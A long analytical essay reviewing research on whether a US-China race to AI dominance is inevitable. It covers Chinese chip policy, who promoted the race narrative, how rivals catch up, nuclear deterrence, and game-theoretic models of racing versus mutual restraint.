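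As evidence, Werner cites what China did after the export controls of October 2022. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, sped up work on its own chipmaking tools and changed its tax incentives to encourage research. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. These moves suggest that Chinese policy reacts to American policy, but Werner notes that the fund was the third such round in a decade. The first two, in 2014 and 2019, came before the controls, so China already wanted its own chip industry, and the controls probably strengthened that desire.

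A government may build chip factories to secure its supply rather than to seek dominance. Any country that lost access to an essential component from a rival would try to make its own. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that U.S. export controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and that Chinese developers turned to more efficient models and software. Both are ordinary reactions that don't depend on what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence.

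The effects of American policy are better documented than the effects of American talk, for which the most direct evidence is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, on the race for global dominance, and complained that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is common, American declarations affect China by weakening the people who would have argued for restraint. But this is a single remark, and it doesn't show what Chinese AI policymakers thought.

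Werner believes that AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage, and she wouldn't want policy to aim at parity with China. She also accepts that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if China were accelerating as fast as it could while the United States lagged behind. In 2024 she put China about a year behind the United States. The gap has narrowed since then, but China is still behind.

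### Who told the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the race story comes from the United States. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he compares how people in the United States and China talk about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his remark that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He finds that the story of a race for lasting geopolitical dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States, and that it misdescribes China's approach to AI in important respects.

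He considers it plausible that a country leading in AI could at some point hold its lead indefinitely and turn it into global power. But he thinks the idea that both governments are already competing to do this is a fiction.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released a longer study, "When the Chips Are Down", which follows the story through American politics. It compares what companies and investors said in advertisements, white papers, congressional hearings and submissions to government with what they wanted from government at the time. The Transformer article, written by one of the study's co-authors, draws on it heavily and adds material on contracts, donations and the careers of officials, along with interviews with China specialists.

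Technology companies and investors have invoked competition with China for almost a decade. In 2017 Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the government for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, then under scrutiny for the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The data company Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir pushed for a larger military AI budget to counter China, and both won large contracts. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's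 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal.

Other writers have found the same pattern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and members of Congress describing AI as a race or a global competition. In one of the quotes, a speaker at a hearing said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not burden developers with European-style rules. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes how companies and security officials used the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support. The institute's later *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

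Transformer reports that people have used the race to argue for opposite policies. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told the publication. Officials in the Biden administration who expected AGI soon used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, in the Trump administration, held that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Anthropic wants tighter controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Each position fits what its holder sells or believes about AGI.

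### An interested witness can be right

These studies show that the race story has been useful to many people, but it may still be true, just as a flood warning may be correct even if it comes from a company that sells flood defences. The story has also been used for opposite purposes, but this doesn't refute it, since people who agree that a threat is real often disagree about how to meet it.

Motive affects how much weight to give someone's word. If most of the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence came from companies that profit from the idea, we should discount it and look for evidence elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues note that groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies have exaggerated foreign threats before. But they think that some of today's advocates believe what they are saying, and the Transformer article makes the same point.

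Public bodies have less excuse for weak evidence than companies with chips to sell. In 2024, a congressional commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised it for recommending a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". This criticism is more serious than the charge of self-interest because it concerns the evidence itself, but it leaves open whether better evidence exists. Some of what critics cite, such as the absence of any mention of AGI in China's main AI strategy, concerns China's conduct, which is a separate question.

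The critics' sources are also less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the essay and co-wrote the study. One of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, and another, Hashim, is Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues rely on both the essay and the study to say that the story comes from the American side. We should count these four works as one line of research.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded some of the research groups that, by Transformer's account, shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. The article therefore criticises a network that includes its own funder, which makes it hard to dismiss as a funder's propaganda. Since the same foundation has funded both sides of this argument, we can infer little from funding alone.

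The lobbying record is also limited because it documents only what Americans said to other Americans. It could show that the story was entirely false and self-serving without showing that the story led any Chinese official to change course.

### Could Washington goad Beijing?

Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They argue that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if American talk of a race takes hold. Washington could then "goad Beijing into a contest" that might end with the United States overtaken, a war between nuclear powers, or AI outside anyone's control.

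Much of their argument depends on the words "at least in public", because a secret programme would look the same from outside. But a government trying to build superintelligence would need a great deal of computing power, which is hard to hide. Their conclusion is a forecast, and they don't claim that American talk has already provoked a Chinese race. If China isn't racing, several years of such talk haven't yet provoked one.

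They also suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a war to stop a rival's AI programme less likely. This makes the forecast less certain, because officials who dismiss superintelligence won't rush to build it just because Americans keep announcing that they will. The risks of a war and of a race both rise as AI improves and the idea becomes easier to believe, and American declarations will then alarm Beijing more than they did in 2024. If that is right, the years in which the talk did little harm are poor evidence about the years to come.

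A race may also have several causes. China has economic reasons to develop AI, its companies compete with one another, and its government wants better tools of control. American pressure could add to these causes without being necessary, so the race may well continue if that pressure stops. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition with China is real but thinks that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of it could produce outcomes far worse than the threat. A critic can take the same view without claiming that China would do nothing if America did nothing.

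### What the critics have to show

Critics need evidence from the Chinese side to show that seeking the lead helps to make the race, and not only that the story is useful to companies. The best evidence would be decisions on budgets, computing power or military programmes that followed American words or actions and that Chinese officials justified by pointing to them. The decisions would also have to be steps towards dominance. A new chip factory wouldn't be enough, but a national programme that pooled computing power to build superintelligence would be hard to explain as anything else.

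They would also have to show that holding back would help *now*. Even if pressure made China race, removing the pressure might not make it stop. A government that has spent years hearing that its rival wants global dominance may see a softer tone as a trick or a pause until the next election. Restraint can't calm Beijing's fears unless Beijing notices and believes it, so *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on international relations research for ways a state can make its restraint believable. It recommends restraint for the United States' own benefit, since a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging.

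Finally, the size of the effect matters. Even if American pressure makes a Chinese bid for dominance more likely, an American lead could reduce the bid's chance of success by more.

The inevitability premise is a claim about what China would do if the United States held back, which advocates who rely on it haven't observed. They therefore can't dismiss the case that seeking the lead helps to make the race just because it, too, is hard to prove.

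## The case that no one need dominate

Suppose that China would race whatever the United States did. It still wouldn't follow that one of them must dominate. The inevitability premise allows for only two outcomes, dominance by a democracy and dominance by an authoritarian state, and so leaves out at least four others:

- In a lasting rivalry, several states have powerful AI, none gets far ahead for long, and each can deter the others.
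- With wide diffusion, so many countries, companies and individuals have powerful AI that no government can control the rest, though some of them may do great harm.
- Under negotiated limits, the main powers agree not to build the systems that could make one of them dominant, or to build them only under shared rules.
- After a loss of control, no state dominates because AI systems no longer answer to any state. The essay Keep The Future Human expects the present course to end this way.

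A lead turns into dominance only if five conditions hold. The leader's AI must be well ahead of its rivals', and the leader must turn that advantage into military or economic power. The rivals must fail to catch up in time and must be unable to retaliate. The leader must also be willing to use its power. If each condition had a four in five chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. These figures are invented, and a single development, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, could bring about several of the conditions together. But anyone who calls dominance inevitable must think every condition is close to certain.

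### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which companies don't release for download. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, up from the three months it had reported the previous October. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for some skills: six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

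These figures compare open models with closed ones, but the gap between China and the United States is similar because several of the best Chinese models are open. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, higher than the 149.1 of Qwen 3.6 Plus, a model that Alibaba offers only through its own service. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6, and it scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score five months before Kimi K2.6 came out.

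The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It cautions that private testers often access Chinese models through outside services, which may make the models perform worse.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60.

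Even if we double Epoch's figure, the followers have roughly what the leaders had eight months ago. That lead may matter a good deal to companies and armies, but it plainly isn't enough to dominate the world. The followers can also do harm. Epoch's researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. We can't infer from these figures how much a gap of four or eight months will matter once AI is far more capable.

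### From better models to power

Advocates of racing seem to imagine a threshold, such as AGI, beyond which a country has a decisive advantage over everyone who hasn't reached it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest numbering the levels of AI capability to see what this assumes. A country at level 30 might well overpower one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could overpower one at level 29. If AI improves in many small steps, no single step gives anyone dominance, and whether one country can dominate another depends on how far apart they are.

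The leading country would also need time to build weapons and retrain its army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. James Fearon makes a related point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Even if an AI system produced a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, people would still have to set up factories, settle thousands of small decisions and teach an army to fight differently. They would disagree about many of those decisions, and better AI wouldn't remove the disagreements.

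Amodei's data centre full of geniuses could presumably help with factories too, so these delays may not last decades. But they don't need to last that long for a rival to catch up. If the leader needs two years to build its new weapons and the rival is six months behind in AI, the rival will have similar designs long before the leader finishes building. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher with a chapter in the same collection, thinks China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because it expects to be better at putting the technology to use.

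### Whether rivals can catch up

What ChinaTalk calls drafting can work even when the leader is secretive. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 while saying little about how it worked. The release still showed that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before it answered, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Distillation is more direct. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

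Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. For decades only a few countries have been able to build stealth aircraft, or the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Those leads rest on factories, huge investment and skills learned on the job, which spies can't easily steal. The ideas behind AI spread fast, but AI also depends on chips, which spread more slowly, so a country that can't protect its ideas may still hold a rival back by denying it chips. That strengthens the case for export controls, but only as long as computing power is what a rival most lacks.

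Theft could close the gap faster than imitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the top level would stop a determined operation by a leading state. Most people put the AI companies at level two or three, and no company could reach the top level in a few months. A government that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the leader's best system at once. The government would still need enough chips to run the system, and a country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run far fewer copies.

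A rival with no hope of catching up might try to slow the leader down by sabotaging its data centres or firing missiles at them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a government that expected permanent subjugation would be strongly tempted to do so. They don't claim that any of these methods is sure to work, because AI may also improve defences. Sabotage might well prevent dominance, but it could start a war.

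### Whether rivals can hit back

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this ability changed international politics more than the size of the explosions did. Before 1945, a country like North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion far too dangerous, and American pressure hasn't stopped it from building more. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, the United States still couldn't safely invade.

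To escape this situation, a leader would need AI that could either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AI will make either possible. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and the rival could put out decoys. The AI planning the attack would have no data to estimate the odds of success, however intelligent it was. A cyberattack might cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons, but probably only for a while, and states can isolate their command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

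Fearon thinks missile defence faces even worse obstacles. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a government that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Aschenbrenner disagrees. He has claimed that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept that he could be right but think it far from obvious, since physics limits how much submarine engine noise anyone can pick up through churning seawater. They also expect threatened states to respond, perhaps by letting more officers order a launch or by building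 a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Such measures would probably preserve deterrence but would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

We can always imagine an AI system powerful enough to overcome every countermeasure. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, citizens couldn't safely trust even their own government with it, so racing to get it first would make little sense. This reply doesn't show that such a system is impossible, but an advocate who relies on unlimited AI to argue that a lead would bring dominance also makes dominance by a democracy much more frightening.

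The nuclear argument helps the case for holding back. Advocates of a democratic lead most fear Chinese dominance over the United States, and American nuclear weapons are the obstacle to it. If Fearon is right, a United States that fell behind in AI would still have submarines that China couldn't reliably find.

America's allies and partners might be worse off. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are very high, which is why American weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If the United States lost the AI race, they think, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to intervene elsewhere, such as against Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon worries that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. So nuclear deterrence may prevent any country from dominating the whole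 world but still leave weaker countries exposed to dominance by a neighbour.

It is also poorly suited to countering pressure that falls short of invasion. As Mueller's chapter makes clear, a government can't easily punish a cyberattack or an act of sabotage that it can't trace. AI could also make propaganda more effective, though Fearon thinks it fanciful that one state could persuade huge majorities in another to believe whatever it liked. He expects people to become more divided and distrustful instead, which would weaken a democracy without putting anyone else in charge of it.

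### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. The Chinese government would then know that AGI was possible and would have a strong reason to hurry. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, seek United Nations approval for air strikes on them, or share the technology in return for concessions. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern wants advocates of racing to say which of these they have in mind and why they think a government would actually do it.

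Arbel and Tokson argue that victory in the AI race would last only if the winner conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research and kept watch indefinitely, or threatened annihilation to force permanent submission. Anthropic's plan to use a lead for safety work and international rules is much milder and wouldn't amount to dominance. China would presumably keep developing AI in the meantime.

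Gwern draws a comparison with the years after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but no American government was going to do it.

An authoritarian government might have fewer scruples, and Goldstein and Salib warn that any country with AGI would be tempted to attack before its rivals had it too. The leader's reluctance to dominate is therefore a poor safeguard if China leads. But that reluctance matters for the premise, because a democracy could win the race and then decline to dominate anyone, an outcome the premise rules out.

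### If AI speeds up AI research

The best reason to think a short lead could become dominance is that recursive self-improvement could turn into an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast.

Suppose, as a simplification, that AI doubles in power every four months and that a rival is four months behind. The leader is then always twice as powerful. If the doubling time falls to one month and the rival is still four months behind, the leader becomes 16 times as powerful. So the short lags that Epoch measures aren't enough to show whether the leader would dominate.

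But the leader's advantage will keep growing only if the doubling time keeps falling. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI companies will run into shortages of hardware and electricity. If progress slows again, the rival goes through the same burst four months later and the gap closes. The leader would have only those four months to make its position permanent, and in that time it would have to find a way past the rival's nuclear weapons, build whatever that required and decide to act. A software breakthrough wouldn't be enough unless the new systems could also do the building extremely fast.

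Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state can't use AI to dominate unless it keeps control of the AI. An intelligence explosion would make the leader more likely to get far ahead but also more likely to lose control, because systems would improve so fast that people would have less time to test them or notice that something had gone wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the explosion as a sure route to national dominance. It is less comforting than the other arguments that nobody need dominate, since in this case the leader fails because everyone loses.

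The physicist Max Tegmark bases his whole case against the "entente" strategy on that danger. Under this strategy the United States and its allies race to stay ahead, which he considers contrary to American security interests whatever one's ethics or politics. If nobody knows how to control AGI, a race to build it has no winner. American and Chinese leaders would then each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building it, even without a treaty, and afterwards a shared reason to stop everyone else. The United States wouldn't have to trust the goodwill of a rival that held back out of fear of the technology.

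But the leaders would have to believe in the danger, and Trump's response to Amodei's call to slow down suggests that he doesn't. Even someone who does could accept Tegmark's reasoning and still prefer to race, if they thought permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than a loss of control. Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own side should build it. His argument would also fail if researchers learned to control such systems reliably, because someone could then win the race.

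### Whether a world without a dominant power would last

An advocate can accept that nobody need dominate and still think the alternatives, such as a rivalry between nuclear states with powerful AI, are too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing the line that would justify a nuclear response. They also worry that AI could leave leaders with less time to think in a crisis.

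Mueller's chapter adds the risk of a preventive attack. Even if Fearon is right that no AI system could disarm a nuclear power, a frightened government that thought otherwise might strike first. Wide diffusion brings a different danger, that individuals and small groups will use AI to make biological weapons. Fearon fears this more than a war between great powers, because among eight billion people somebody would surely try.

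If these dangers are severe enough, a single dominant democracy might be safer than a balance between rivals. But pursuing dominance could start a war, because a government has most reason to launch a preventive attack when it believes its rival is about to become dominant. Advocates of dominance have to weigh that risk against the benefits. Dominance might also do little to stop small groups with biological weapons, unless the dominant state watched everyone very closely. Fearon sees more hope in cooperation, since the United States and China both want to keep such weapons out of private hands.

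Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks a fast race might be safer. In her view, the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge what their rivals can do, and a quick, open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, replies that speed is itself the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Even if Kreps is right about speed, her proposal also depends on openness, and a government that hopes to dominate its rival has strong reason to hide its progress.

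## How each side's choice depends on the other's

The claim that a rival will race anyway is about how one government chooses when the result also depends on what another government does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, lets us state the claim exactly. A table lists how good each combination of choices is for each side. A combination is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

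### Two games that look alike

People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually have the **prisoner's dilemma** in mind. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the game in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they kept quiet. For two states that can each race for superiority in AI or hold back, the game might look like this. The democracy's payoff comes first in each cell and the rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

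| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Democracy races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the democracy gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If the rival races, the democracy gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 10 if both had held back. In this game "they will race anyway" is correct, and neither side has much reason to trust a promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking it.

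Now suppose a side that races alone gets only 2, perhaps because it is likely to lose control of what it builds. If the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a **trust dilemma**.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Democracy races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so a mutual race remains stable. But a side that expects restraint now gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is also stable, and both sides prefer it to a race. "They will race anyway" describes one of these two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

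*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence has the payoffs in the second table. Seeing two states race wouldn't show whether this is right, because the games in both tables can end in a race. Evidence that each state fears being the only one to hold back wouldn't show it either, because that fear is present in both games. The games differ only in what a state would do if it were sure the other would hold back.

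The two sides may also have different payoffs. Suppose American leaders have the preferences in the second table and Chinese leaders have those in the first. The Chinese government then races whatever the United States does, and the best American reply is to race too. The premise is true in this case, even though the United States would have preferred mutual restraint. Critics of the premise therefore need to show that both sides would prefer mutual restraint.

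### Racing by cutting corners

Most later models of an AI race build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

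A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team, so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the stable level of safety is

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and two teams that hate losing as much as disaster, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams cut their enmity by half, both take full precautions and the danger disappears.

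Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities exactly, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. The leading team can see how close its rival is, and when the gap is small it drops nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for anyone who hopes openness will calm a race, but the danger comes from knowing a rival's capabilities, which an inspector who checks only whether the rival is keeping a promise need not reveal. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust.

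The model describes how a race affects safety, but we can't use it to determine whether anyone has to race, because it assumes that every team competes and that one of them finishes first. The teams choose only how carefully to compete.

### Where one game turns into the other

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find both games in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, despite its title. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. Whenever either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of misuse, war or lost control.

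Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), and it pays c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game) if c is the larger. To take invented numbers, let being first be worth 100 more than being second, and let the slower country have a 20% chance. Accelerating alone is then worth 30. If the two governments put the shared danger at 20, they are stuck in a race, and if they put it at 40, mutual restraint is stable.

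A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate in either case, because it will incur c anyway and may as well improve its chances. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge they could change. If a second racer added as much danger as the first, a country that put the danger above the gain would hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues also assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, that the two countries are alike, and that they agree about the benefits and the risks. The first builds part of the inevitability premise into the model. The last is a strong assumption to make about Washington and Beijing.

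Some formal models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the danger of losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety always loses by this measure. The paper leaves out loss of control on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a later one. If leaders think this way, the prisoner's dilemma follows, but it depends on their ignoring the danger, which they might stop doing.

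A blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), gives a simple rule for how large the danger has to be. It assumes that the first superintelligence to arrive settles everything, and it counts a world where nobody builds one as zero. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, racing alone beats mutual restraint only when the chance of catastrophe is below

W ÷ (W + D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if it is 99 times as bad, the line is 1%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a trust dilemma is at least plausible. Sam Altman has said only that the chance isn't zero. A commenter under the post objects that the value of winning may be larger than it looks, because a leader who hopes superintelligence will let him live for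 centuries could gain a great deal personally.

The dividing line depends on how a state values racing alone compared with mutual restraint. The state doesn't lose to a rival in either case, so how bad losing would be doesn't affect the line, even though fear of losing drives most of the rhetoric. That fear matters once a state is unsure what the rival will do.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result. In its first game, also a prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

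### How much trust is enough

A state in a trust dilemma doesn't need to be certain that its rival will hold back. Let q be the chance that the rival does. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could last even if inspectors missed a lot.

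That low figure depends on treating a race, scored at 1, as almost as bad as holding back alone, scored at 0. An advocate of seeking the lead would deny this, since the democracy might well win the race. A better test uses the blog post's assumptions, with a 15% chance of catastrophe and a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 63% confident that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, it needs to be about 89% confident. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but in the second a nervous government will probably race.

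Katzke and Futerman score a race so low because the military advantage that motivates it also makes it more dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. But they argue that a larger advantage would give a rival more reason to attack the project or steal from it, make a loss of control worse, and make it easier for whoever commanded the system to overthrow democracy at home.

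This is a good argument against anyone who counts only the rewards of a decisive advantage. But Katzke and Futerman also conclude that both states will prefer not to build superintelligence if these dangers are more than negligible. This is hasty, because whether a state prefers restraint depends on how large the dangers are compared with the prize. They also assume that both governments want security rather than expansion. An ambitious rival might accept the same dangers for the chance to dominate, and would then have the preferences in the first table.

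In one of their own examples, a state races even though it thinks its rival probably won't build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the 20% below 10%.

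States can raise confidence in an agreement by letting each other check compliance. But Katzke and Futerman, drawing on arms control research, argue that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. This problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look the same and the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general fits that description, so they expect a treaty on all of it to fail. A project to build superintelligence would be easier to single out, because at present it would need enormous data centres and no economy yet depends on superintelligence, which nobody has built. They concede that such a project would be harder to single out if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or to do it with far less computing power.

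A state's incentive to cheat on an agreement also depends on how fast the other side can detect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) values a lasting agreement at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, and considers how likely the first state to cheat is to win the race that follows. If the other side notices at once, the cheating state's chance is close to one half. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0 and the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, cheating is then worth about 0.85, less than keeping the agreement. If the cheating state could build a hidden lead and win 90% of the time, cheating would be worth 1.53. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same pattern among AI companies that agree to slow down. The longer a company can use a new model internally before its rivals see it, the more it gains by breaking the agreement.

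Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and if one country accelerates, its rival accelerates in every later round. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, mutual restraint can last, provided ordinary AI benefits the two countries more when both are careful than when both rush. If AGI may arrive in the next round, the threat of later punishment has little effect, and the situation is close to a single choice. Restraint is therefore easiest to establish early in this model. In Root's model, by contrast, repeated play makes the competition worse, so we can't count on time to produce trust.

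### Leaders, laggards and four worlds

The games so far treat the two sides as equals, but China is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which one state is ahead. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and a third, Dung, co-wrote two of the papers against racing that earlier sections draw on. However, anyone can check the mathematics, which is in an appendix.

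Each state either races or pauses, and four quantities determine what it should do:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead, in computing power, research and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where the loser of the race is as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of lost control** is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than total defeat by the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues do.
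- **Technological uncertainty** is meant to capture doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it makes the contest more like a coin toss and reduces what a state gains by cutting corners.

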